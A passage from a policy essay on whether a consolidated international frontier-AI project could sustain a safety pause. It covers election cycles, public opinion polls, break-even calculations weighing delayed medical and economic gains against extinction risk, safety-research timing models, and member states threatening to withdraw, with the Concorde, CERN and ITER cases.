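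The paper's tests suggest that voters responded to who received relief money, rather than being short-sighted as its title implies. Relief won votes when it went to individuals but not when it went to shared needs such as clearing debris. If voters simply forgot older spending, spending in the year before the election should have had more effect than spending over three years, and it did not. Voters also gave no credit for preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. A pause is very unlike a payment to individuals, since everybody shares the benefit and nobody receives anything.

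*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the conclusion that voters don't value prevention. In its large national surveys, most Americans preferred prevention to relief, supported spending more on prevention even when that meant higher taxes or less relief, and rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were also as likely to pass as other measures. Healy and Malhotra measured only election results, and voters can't reward spending they haven't heard about. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly think their constituents care more about relief, so officials who invest in prevention may not bother to publicise it.

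Both studies could be right, but neither closely matches the case of a pause. A pause would be front-page news, unlike a new flood channel, so voters would know which leader to credit, but they still would not know whether it had prevented anything. Its costs would be just as well known, whereas hardly anyone notices $195 million in a federal budget.

Governments sometimes accept short-term sacrifices for long-term benefits. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs studied pension policy in four countries and identified three conditions for this. Leaders need to feel reasonably safe from being voted out, they need to believe the forecast of long-term benefits, and they need institutions that can resist interest groups trying to shift the costs onto others. Consolidation might help with the third condition because no competing AI companies would be left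 to lobby for their own models, though contractors would still lobby for their work to continue. It would do little to make the forecasts more believable. Pension planners know roughly how many people will retire in 20 years, but a board deciding on a pause may have only ambiguous test results and no past catastrophes from which to estimate the risk.

### Ten members and their elections

In a joint project, at least one member government will usually be campaigning. If ten members each hold an election every four years, on unrelated dates, each has a one-in-four chance of an election during a twelve-month pause. The chance that at least one of them has an election in that time is 1 − 0.75<sup>10</sup>, or about 94%.

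| Length of the pause | At least one member has an election | At least six of the ten do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 19% | Under 0.1% |
| 6 months | 74% | Under 0.1% |
| 12 months | 94% | 2% |
| 24 months | Over 99% | 38% |

The effect of elections depends on how many members it takes to end the pause. If any one member can end it, a year-long pause will almost certainly overlap with an election campaign in a country whose government could end it alone. If it takes six, the chance that six members will have elections during the year is only 2%. These are probabilities of elections, not of decisions to restart, and some governments would campaign on keeping the pause.

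The calendars are also less independent than the example assumes. In Britain and Japan, both among the founders in Forethought's plan for an allied project, the government can call an election when it chooses, within a legal limit. A prime minister could hold one before the drawbacks of a pause became obvious. Dubois notes that some economists have suggested a common election date for neighbouring countries, to stop one country's cycle from spilling over into others. That would give a joint project long stretches without elections, but every member would then campaign at once.

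If one funder dominates, as the United States would in Forethought's plan, its elections matter far more than any other member's. A quarter of twelve-month periods include a US presidential election, and half include either a presidential or a midterm election. Because the dates are fixed, a president could start a one-year pause just after a vote and finish it a year before the next. But warning signs could appear at any time. If one appeared in the summer before an election, the president could refuse to pause even if the other nine members were willing.

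### When slowing down is popular

In 2026, American public opinion favored slower AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September. In the poll, 64% (with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points) said that AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and only 8% said too slowly. About 8 in 10 wanted the government to put a high priority on keeping AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half wanted it to put a high priority on promoting innovation, and slightly fewer on competing with China.

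Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. Like the statements from company heads, these polls are better evidence of support for pacing development than for pausing it.

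The midterm elections in November gave some evidence that the views people express in polls also affect how they vote. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about AI data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. Groups that had spent heavily on candidates friendly to the AI industry did badly. Most of the Republicans they backed lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). These groups were already changing tactics before the vote because the backlash came from both parties, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

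This is weaker evidence for a pause than it looks. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so many of those Republicans might have lost anyway. People can also object to a data centre near their homes without worrying about losing control of AI. They would welcome a halt to construction, but a halt to training might not satisfy them if the data centres kept running.

Consolidation could also weaken support for a slowdown. A politician who calls for one can now leave the costs to unpopular companies and their investors. If the government owned the project, taxpayers would pay for the idle chips. They would also have to trust officials to say when the danger was real. In an AP-NORC poll, 39% of respondents trusted neither party to handle AI well.

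A pause would probably win votes most easily if it followed a frightening incident, came with visible help for people who lost work, and had the opposition's prior agreement. The help would matter because voters in Healy and Malhotra's data rewarded money that reached individuals. Nordhaus's preferred remedy for the business cycle also involved agreement, with governments negotiating economic plans with their opponents, unions and employers. Mises Wire objects that Nordhaus's own data showed no cycle in Canada or Japan, even though neither had such planning. Prior agreement seems better suited to a pause, because a party that had agreed to the pause would find it harder to campaign against it.

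### Trump and Burnham

Popular support does not guarantee that a leader will act on it. Less than six weeks before the midterms, and at about the time of the AP-NORC poll, Donald Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" because he wanted to keep the lead over China. Yet voters cared more about keeping AI under human control than about competing with China, and even most Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. The constitution also bars Trump from another term, which should make short-term unpopularity easier to bear. His position therefore seems to come more from rivalry with China and doubts about the danger than from fear of voters. That same week, as Condon reported, Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, so even a leader who rejects a slowdown may accept less demanding precautions.

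On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office published Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon start to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The two leaders differ sharply in tone, but they also stand to lose very different amounts from a slowdown. The leading developers are mostly American companies, so Britain would bear only a small share of the losses. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, and human control does not necessarily require a pause. The call is good evidence that an elected leader can see advantage in talking about loss of control, but it gives little indication of whether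 Burnham would shut down a project that Britain had paid for.

### Governments and agencies that face no election

Governments without competitive elections can also face pressure to avoid short-term losses. Dubois lists studies that found political cycles under authoritarian or one-party rule in Egypt, Mexico, Malaysia, South Korea and China. Such rulers still need enough popularity to avoid protests or removal, and their legitimacy may depend on fast growth. Journalists and opposition parties also have less power to expose a warning that officials have buried.

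China's position in September 2026 shows that a government without elections may still choose not to slow AI development. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that a foreign ministry spokesperson said the country had no plans to do so. The head of the Ministry of State Security, meanwhile, warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party. China faces a rival, so its position is limited evidence of what it would do without one. But the warning does suggest that an unelected government might worry most about dangers to its own rule.

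Democracies can also hand a decision to people who don't stand for election. Central banks are the best-known example. When they set interest rates independently, a government can't cut rates before a vote. Most of the studies Dubois surveys find that independent central banks reduce political cycles, although cycles seem to have persisted in Germany and the United States.

An independent AI board could protect a pause in the same way, because its members would not lose their jobs over idle data centres. But central bankers usually have a published inflation target, and the public can see when they miss it. An AI board would have to act on contested estimates of a catastrophe that had never happened, which would make its decisions harder to defend and political interference harder to detect. Dubois notes that governments can gain credibility with financial markets by giving up control of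 interest rates. They would get no such reward for giving up control of a frontier AI project, and the legislature could still replace the board or cut its budget if a pause became unpopular enough.

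## The medical and economic gains a pause delays

A board that never faced voters might still refuse to pause, because stronger AI could cure diseases and raise incomes, and a pause would delay both. These delayed benefits are B in the pause condition, and they would be just as large if the project had no rivals.

### The case against waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could cure all diseases and restore old people to health. He is a philosopher who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, where waiting for a better surgeon only makes sense if the patient is likely to live long enough to meet one.

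Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years and greatly speed up economic growth. Two months after calling for a slower pace, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". The essay gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. A worldwide project would remove only the first, so Amodei would still have reasons to oppose a halt even without rivals. However, Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

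### What a pause would hold up

During a pause in frontier training, doctors and scientists could go on using existing models, and hospitals and companies would probably need years to make full use of them. The pause would delay only the gains that require a stronger model, and nobody knows exactly which gains those are. A model that can help organise a clinical trial may be unable to work out how to regrow the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys.

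Bostrom doubts that systems just short of human-level AI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need extensive trials and then have to reach patients around the world. How much this weakens the case against a pause depends on which step is slowest. If discovery is slowest, delaying stronger AI by a year postpones cures by about a year, however long the trials take. But if laboratories already have more promising drugs than they can test, stronger AI would mostly add to the backlog, and a year's pause might delay treatments by much less than a year.

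### A break-even for one year's delay

Suppose only stronger AI could avert a share f of yearly deaths D, and a pause delays it by t years. The pause then costs f × D × t lives. If it also lowers the probability that AI kills everyone by Δp, it saves Δp × N lives on average, where N is the world's population. The two are equal when

Δp = (f × D × t) / N

If AI could avert a tenth of the world's 60 million deaths a year, a one-year pause would result in 6 million additional deaths. That is about 0.07% of the world's 8.2 billion people, so the pause saves lives in expectation if it reduces the probability that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.07 percentage points. A six-month pause would need to reduce it by half as much. If the catastrophe would kill only half of humanity, the required reduction doubles.

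The answer changes with what the board counts. The table shows the cut in risk needed to justify a delay of one year.

| Assumption | Required cut, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stronger AI averts a tenth of deaths; every life counts equally | 0.07 |
| The same, counting years of life | 0.02 |
| The same, with later years discounted at 3% a year | 0.03 |
| Counting undiscounted years of life, and stronger AI also makes everyone's life 10% better | 0.24 |
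| Stronger AI ends nearly all deaths and people then live for centuries | 0.7 |
| A tenth of deaths, but only a one-in-four chance that the pause reduces risk | 0.29 if it does |

Counting years of life lowers the figure because disease mostly kills older people. The second row assumes patients saved by AI would live another 10 years, while the average victim of a catastrophe would lose 40. Discounting gives less weight to years further in the future, which raises the figure slightly because it shrinks the 40 years more than the 10. Accounting for quality of life has a larger effect because a pause postpones the improvement for everybody, including the healthy.

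The last row also applies to a board that thinks the pause has a 50% chance of lowering the risk and a 25% chance of raising it by the same amount. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Some involve rivals, such as development moving to less careful countries. Others would remain even if the project were worldwide. People might conclude that an early pause was pointless and refuse a later, more useful one. Dangers from existing AI would last longer because there would be no stronger AI to defend against them, and the system for enforcing the pause could become oppressive.

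Even so, every figure in the table is below one percentage point. In the first worked example of the pause condition, a six-month pause cut the risk from 3% to 2%. That would save 82 million lives on average and lose about 3 million on the basic assumption. That example used a B of 0.4 units out of 100, roughly ten times what these deaths alone would justify. Medical gains are therefore a weak reason to refuse a short pause that would reduce the risk by that much, but a good reason to refuse one that would reduce it by only 0.01 points. They are a much stronger reason to refuse a halt of several decades. For a 30-year halt, the required cut in risk grows to about 2 percentage points on the basic assumption, and to more than 20 if stronger AI would have ended nearly all deaths.

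### Bostrom on how long to wait

Bostrom argued in 2003 that if possible future people count as much as those alive today, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The 2026 paper counts only people who already exist, and its conclusion is very different.

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If it succeeds, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, so they can expect to live another 1,400 years. A launch with probability x of killing everybody increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so Bostrom would accept a risk of up to 97%. If success added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33%.

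A project can also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's model, it should launch once the remaining risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 19%. The next table, taken from the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows the best delay at that rate of progress. Each column keeps the previous column's assumptions.

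| Risk if launched now | Years of life only | 3% discounting | Life after launch twice as good | Aversion to gambling with one's life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |

These delays look too short. Bostrom assumes that everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year, so the model overstates deaths in the first year of waiting by more than a factor of three. With the real death rate and a starting risk of 20%, about 0.75% of the people alive would die during the first year of waiting, while the risk would fall by 2 percentage points. Waiting would be worthwhile until the risk fell to about 7%, which would take around ten years instead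 of eight months. With discounting and a doubled quality of life, the best delay would be about two years instead of none. On these assumptions, a project that started with a 5% risk should still launch at once.

Others object to the basic approach. Bostrom notes that the probability of killing everyone can also stand for the expected share of people killed. Critics reply that the model would then accept killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader pointed out that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that the paper works out what follows from one moral view without claiming that view is right. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

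The people in charge might have personal reasons to favour speed. On Bostrom's analysis, the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch because they are less likely to survive a delay. Binder (2021) similarly finds in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept greater risks than would be best for humanity. Heads of government are usually older than most of their citizens, so a leader who thought only of personal survival would tend to pause too little.

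### Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones weighs extinction against income. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that appeared in a journal the following year, supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by g and kills everyone with probability δ. Another year is worthwhile as long as

g > δ × v

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6.

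If AI adds 10% a year to consumption at a yearly extinction risk of 1%, society should keep using it until v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, and v rises slowly. Society would use AI for 40 years, accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, and become 55 times richer if it survived. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, extra income loses its value faster, and society would stop after four and a half years, when it was 57% richer and had accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2%, society would stop immediately in either case, because the expected loss of 12% would exceed the 10% gain.

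Jones calls these yearly risks "completely made up", but the finding about wealth depends on them least. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, even infinite consumption would make a year of life only about a sixth more valuable than it is now, so vast wealth does little to justify risking extinction. Longer lives are a stronger justification because they can be compared directly with the lives at risk. Jones finds that if AI sharply reduced mortality, people could rationally accept large existential risks.

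Jones compares using AI for longer with stopping for good, whereas a pause only postpones growth. Suppose the economy grows by 2% during a one-year pause, then by 10% a year forever, and the board discounts the future at 3% a year. With Jones's preferences, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts extinction risk by about 0.8 percentage points under logarithmic utility, or 0.3 under the higher risk aversion. Lost growth can therefore matter more than the deaths in the basic break-even. This holds only if stronger AI makes the economy grow about five times as fast as the 2% a year the United States has averaged over the past 150 years.

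*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model so that pausing can make AI safer. A correction to its code in 2025 revealed cases in which some pause was optimal. In a 2025 paper, Jones asked how much society should spend to reduce the risk. The values in the earlier paper suggest a large sum. If a 40-year-old's life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, or two and a half years of consumption.

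People with low incomes gain more from extra consumption, so Jones expects them to be more willing to gamble. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about people whose lives are currently hard. Rich and poor members of a worldwide project could therefore disagree about a pause even if they agreed on the danger.

### Risk that builds up with time and with progress

A pause reduces some risks and prolongs others. According to Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026) separates risk that accrues with time from risk that accrues with progress. Gan compares them to the dangers of a climb, in which each day high on the mountain is dangerous and so is each new stretch of the ascent. A slower climber covers the same stretches but spends more days high on the mountain.

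For AI, state hazard is the danger of having a model in use for another month, and step hazard is the danger of building a more capable one. Suppose state hazard adds 0.5 percentage points of risk a month and the remaining steps add 10 in total. The total risk is then about 19% if development takes 18 months and about 28% if it takes 36. In this example, slowing down increases the total risk unless researchers use the time to make the models safer.

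Aschenbrenner made a similar argument for speed in 2020, suggesting that humanity may be in a "time of perils", rich enough to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth could shorten this period and improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raised the danger in the short term. Bostrom and Jones mostly treat the danger as coming from launching or using AI, so they say less about how the speed of development affects it.

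In Gan's simulations, the effect of a slowdown on risk depends heavily on its form. If safety research achieved nothing, holding capability research to 7.7% of computing power would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. But a 12-month pause at the start would lower it by 4.7 points. The early models are not very dangerous, and the stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so the lab later passes more quickly through the most dangerous stages. A pause that began after about month 13 would raise the risk.

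This conflicts with the worry that chips piling up during a pause would make the restart more dangerous. The disagreement comes from the assumption in Gan's model that step hazard depends on how much capability the lab gains, not how fast. If very fast progress leaves people too little time to notice problems, a build-up of chips could easily make a pause harmful.

### Gan's model of safety research

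Gan divides a lab's growing computing power among three uses: serving customers, capability research and safety research. Capability, F, rises from 0, where AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, where it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, that protects every later model. The rate of catastrophe per month is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e<sup>−S</sup>

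In this formula, h is the state hazard of a model with capability F, and k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Because S reduces both, research done on early models continues to lower the risk from later ones. Each increase of about 0.7 in S halves both hazards.

The scenario uses the AI Futures Project's figures for full-speed development, which are 18 months and a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that a full-speed lab uses half of it for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. A month of safety research at the 5% share has to remove 8.3% of all later danger for the scenario to match the project's 40% risk estimate for regulated development.

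Under Gan's main policy, the lab puts all its computing power into safety research for the first 12 months and does not advance capability. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow the full-speed development path with an eighth of its chips instead of half. It uses the rest for more safety research. The final model arrives after 30 months instead of 18.

This policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. If research is as productive as assumed, the risk falls to 2%. Customers lose all the value of AI services for the first two years, because they get nothing until the final model is ready. Over five years they lose only 13%, because services become so much more valuable later. If full-speed development took 36 months, customers would lose 43% of the five-year value under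 the same policy.

A lab that was confident in its safety research could do this while giving up fewer services. It could learn for seven and a half months, then give customers 39% of its computing power during development. It would lose only 4.1% of five-year services, and the remaining risk would be 8%.

Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, and Gan describes the scenario's numbers as judgments. The 75% starting risk is also much higher than most estimates, including the medians of 5–10% that AI researchers gave in surveys Gan cites. However, the policy lowers risk roughly in proportion, so a starting risk of 5% would fall to about 0.3%. That cut of 4.7 percentage points is well above every one-year break-even calculated so far. A more serious doubt is whether the safety research would be productive, because a year of useless research would bring hardly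 any benefit to offset the delay.

The model can also be used to estimate roughly how customers would fare if a pause gave them all the computing power. Their share would rise from 45% to 100%, which on Gan's valuation would immediately make services about 49% more valuable. Customers would be better off than without a pause for about 13 months. After that, the benefit of the extra computing power would be smaller than the benefit of the better models the lab would otherwise have built. The estimate assumes that customers could make good use of more than twice as much computing power, and it leaves out the later loss from every improvement after the restart arriving late.

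### When to pause

Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AI that could be launched as superintelligence, then pausing before full deployment. Researchers could then study the real system instead of its weaker predecessors. As an illustration, Bostrom assumes that risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the next year. If the risk starts at 20% and the technology is already available, the best pause would last 1.3 years.

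Gan's results support an earlier pause. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its lessons carry over to later models, the best time for a one-year pause is the very beginning. Even if the research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start is month 9 of 18. Waiting until then would leave a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing immediately.

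That is a small gain for a risky plan that would be hard to carry out. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of full-speed development, so a project that misjudged the timing could face most of it before stopping. Sunk costs would also be greatest then, and the promised cures would seem closest. Bostrom may be right that late research is much more productive, but stopping late would take more self-control than stopping early.

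### If members' patience sets the deadline

Gan's model represents a rival only as a deadline. No stage of development may be more than 12 months late, because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. This deadline limits how safe the lab can be. Without any safety work, the final AI model would be 57 times as dangerous as Gan's monthly limit allows. Making it safe enough would take at least 17.2 months, even if all the computing power went to safety research. The deadline allows 30 months in total, so if safety research is less than 57% as productive as expected (17.2 divided by 30), no plan can meet both the limit and the deadline.

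Without a rival, the project could stay within the limit and accept a later completion date. In Gan's simulations, a rule that slows development just enough to stay within the limit causes a delay of 25 months if safety research is half as productive as expected, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Whether the project could wait that long would depend on its members' patience.

Waiting even slightly longer could help customers. If the lab returned to its usual 5% share for safety research once it resumed development, customers would have about 85% of the computing power. This plan breaks Gan's limit with a 12-month deadline and the expected productivity, but by Gan's formula, about 14 months of learning would be enough.

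Analysts can try to estimate a rival's lead, but members' patience is harder to predict. It could run out after six months, especially if their citizens had no access to AI services. At the expected productivity, six months of learning with all the computing power would still remove about three quarters of the later danger. A project unsure of its members' patience would therefore benefit from starting with its most productive safety research and keeping some services running.

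Bostrom also worries that a pause could last too long. When one developer uses up its lead to take precautions, the pause ends once a competitor catches up. A single dominant project or international body has no such limit. Its leaders might postpone the restart each time it came due, or successive leaders might always be young and healthy enough to benefit from waiting. In Bostrom's illustrative figures, after a little more than six years, safety work reduces the remaining risk by only 2% a year. If that risk were 5%, another year would lower it by only 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would barely justify the wait if stronger AI could prevent a tenth of deaths, and would fall far short if it could prevent nearly all of them.

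## Member states that threaten to leave

Some members of a joint project will want to end a pause sooner than others. Suppose nine of ten governments want a long pause and the tenth thinks the danger is exaggerated. If the tenth leaves and keeps training, the project has a competitor again, and R, which consolidation was supposed to remove from the pause condition, is no longer zero. To prevent this, the other nine may shorten the pause or never start it.

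### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a worsening organisation by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and trying to change it, which he called voice. A complaint carries more weight when the member making it could leave, so a member may get its way by threatening to leave even if it would rather stay.

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) describes withdrawal as usually a last attempt to negotiate change. In 2018, Donald Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs for American mail, and dropped the threat before the waiting period for withdrawal ended. He also threatened to leave NATO that year. Other members sped up their promised increases in defence spending, and the United States stayed.

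A member's threat to leave over a pause is credible only if it could continue developing frontier AI alone. It would need enough chips, people who know how to train frontier models, and either a copy of the project's latest model or the time to build its own. Few countries could manage this. Belfield estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could require a 5-gigawatt data centre and a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. If Canada threatened to leave the allied project that Forethought proposes, the other members could ignore the threat. The United States could leave quite easily, but it would rarely need to threaten to because it would hold 52% of the votes.

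A global project would do more than any other form of consolidation to remove outside rivals, but its members would include the most capable potential rivals, the United States and China. Either country could probably leave and develop frontier AI on its own.

### What leaving would forfeit

Suppose one member loses 5 units of value during a ten-month pause, or half a unit a month. If it left on the first day with its models and chips and carried on alone, it would recover 4 of those units. But it would also forfeit F, the value of whatever it shares with the others and can't take with it. It stays only if F is more than 4.

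If F is 3, the member is 1 unit better off outside. The others could persuade it to stay for all ten months by offering it something worth more than 1 unit, such as extra computing power for its hospitals and companies. Or they could shorten the pause. Leaving recovers 0.4 units for each month of the pause, so a member with an F of 3 will tolerate a pause of up to 7.5 months. The threat alone would then shorten the pause by two and a half months.

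If several members could leave, the one with the lowest F would set the limit. Paying members to stay could get expensive, because every government would see that it could get paid for threatening to leave.

F depends mostly on who holds the model weights and where the chips are. Suppose the member values access to the project's models at 3 units and its share of the chips at 2.

| What the member could keep if it left | F | Longest pause it would accept |
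|---|---|---|
| Model weights and chips | 0 | None |
| Model weights only | 2 | 5 months |
| Chips only | 3 | 7.5 months |
| Neither | 5 | 12.5 months |

Damage to trade and alliances would raise F in every row. But a member with chips on its own territory may be closer to the first row than the third. A model has to be loaded onto chips to run, so a government that seized a data centre might get the model's weights too. Tamper-resistant hardware would make this harder, and the project could split the decryption key among its members so that no member could decrypt a stolen copy alone. Neither measure would help if a government already had an unprotected copy, and the project couldn't rule that out because nobody can prove that a file has no duplicates.

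The pause also lowers F. Normally, a departing member's copy of the weights would be out of date within months because the project would have trained something better. During a pause, the copy stays at the frontier, so members have less to lose by leaving just when the project most needs them to stay.

A member without data centres has a weaker threat, at least against a short pause. According to Finke, the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned build for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. Unless the member had started building in advance, a six-month pause could end before it was ready to train. It would also need new chips, which the other members could stop supplying if it left. Belfield sees access to advanced chips as a key incentive for joining. Losing that access would do less to deter a country that already had large data centres,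 because its existing chips would keep working for years.

### Penalties that keep countries from joining

The project could raise F by making membership more valuable or departure more painful. Sharing better models would attract new members as well as retain existing ones. Fines, or a rule that members must keep their chips abroad, would make a departing country worse off than if it had never joined.

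Governments would consider this before signing. In the example, a member with its chips abroad and no copy of the weights would stay through the ten-month pause, because leaving would forfeit 5 units. Joining gives it 3 units of access to models, but it would lose 5 units in a pause that it considers needless. Such a pause would leave it 2 units worse off than if it had stayed outside and never paused, so it should join only if it thinks the chance of one is below 60%. If it could keep its chips at home and leave when the pause began, it would end up only 1 unit worse off, and it should join if it puts the chance below 75%. A government that put the chance at two thirds would therefore join only if it could leave in this way.

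Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* describes the same problem in treaties generally. If leaving is too easy, governments will do it, or threaten to, whenever their obligations become inconvenient, but if it is too hard, they may never reach an agreement, or may break it when their obligations become unexpectedly burdensome. In an AI project, a member could break the agreement by secretly training a model. This might be more dangerous than leaving openly, because the other members would not know they needed to respond.

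### Concorde, CERN and ITER

Governments have tried to leave large joint projects before, usually over money.

Britain and France agreed to build the supersonic airliner Concorde in November 1962. Owen (2002) recounts in *Concorde* that the July draft covered only feasibility studies, with a Treasury limit of £50,000. The final agreement committed the two governments to designing and producing an aircraft, at an estimated development cost of £150–170 million. Its seven short articles, reproduced in Heritage Concorde's *1962 Concorde Treaty*, do not mention withdrawal.

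In June 1964, the British Cabinet concluded that withdrawing from Concorde was not politically practicable. A new Labour government took office that October with a large balance-of-payments deficit and wanted to cancel the project, but France did not. *A Treaty too Far?* (Johnman and Lynch, 2002) recounts that the government then discovered that the agreement had the full force of an international treaty and that Britain might face heavy penalties for withdrawing. Cancelling looked likely to cost more than continuing, so Britain stayed. FlightGlobal relays the story that Harold Macmillan, the prime minister when the treaty was signed, had insisted on a "no-cancellation" clause because he doubted the French would keep going. The treaty contains no such clause, but its lack of any exit provision had a similar effect, on Britain rather than France.

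Concorde shows that a high F can keep a reluctant member from leaving, but the reluctant member of that project wanted to stop it. A treaty that committed its members to building frontier AI could trap cautious governments in the same way.

Spain left CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, at the end of 1968 despite several concessions. According to CERN's *Spain quits*, Spain's dues were 50%, 35% and 20% below the normal level in 1964, 1965 and 1966. Spain then asked for a further 35% off, which CERN's finance committee refused. The Spanish physicist Manuel Aguilar-Benitez reports in *Fifty Years of the IMFP and HEP in Spain (1973-2023)* (2023) that the CERN Council granted 20%. In the summer of 1968, Spain asked to pay half its dues for the next five years and said it would otherwise leave.

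Spain's normal share was only about 4% of the budget, and CERN built its next large accelerator without Spain. Spain lost several of its few particle physicists. It returned in January 1983 with dues that started at 30% of the normal amount and rose to 83% over six years. Spanish physicists had a lot to lose from the departure, but the government made the decision and evidently cared less about those losses. A country's leaders might similarly undervalue what its researchers or patients would lose if it left an AI project.

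Britain won concessions from CERN by threatening to leave. In 1985, a review group recommended that Britain stay in CERN after 1989 only if membership cost significantly less, according to Hansard (1985), the record of the British Parliament. CERN agreed to an outside review of its spending, offered staff early retirement, and adopted a new formula for dues that would lower Britain's share from 1990, mainly at Italy's expense. In December 1988, Britain announced that it would stay, according to Physics Today. The bargaining took about three years, so a government using this tactic against a six-month pause would probably have to start long before the pause began.

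The United States left ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that it had spent six years designing with the European Union, Japan and Russia. By 1998 the projected cost was more than $8 billion. Physics World's *American hesitation puts ITER in limbo* (1998) reported that the other three partners had agreed to continue for another three years. The US Department of Energy wanted to do the same, but Congress insisted on having a say. Congress then cut American funding for ITER from over $50 million to $12.2 million, part of which was for closing down the work, according to the American Institute of Physics's *U.S. May Consider Rejoining ITER* (2002).

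The remaining partners produced a design with slightly reduced aims that they expected to cost about $5 billion. AIP's *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003) recorded that the United States announced in January 2003 that it would rejoin the negotiations. It expected to pay about 10% of the construction costs, according to Physics Today's *US plans to rejoin ITER collaboration*. The United States had lost little by leaving, since nobody was going to build a working fusion power station in those five years, and the project was about half the price when it returned. But the partners had already been looking for savings, so its departure may not have been the main cause of the redesign.

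In all these cases, a government could have left without endangering the others. The cases are therefore better evidence of how governments bargain over joint projects than of how they would behave during a safety pause, when the remaining members would have much more reason to give in.

### How often states leave

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. About half of the departing countries later returned. By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave.

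That figure is less reassuring than it seems, because a government may drop a threat after getting what it wanted. It may also be too high for some organisations. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) found more than 120 threats to leave regional organisations since 1945 and more than 50 actual departures. If every departure followed one of those threats, governments carried out about 40% of the threats. Few of these organisations can have asked their members for a sacrifice as large as a long halt to frontier AI.

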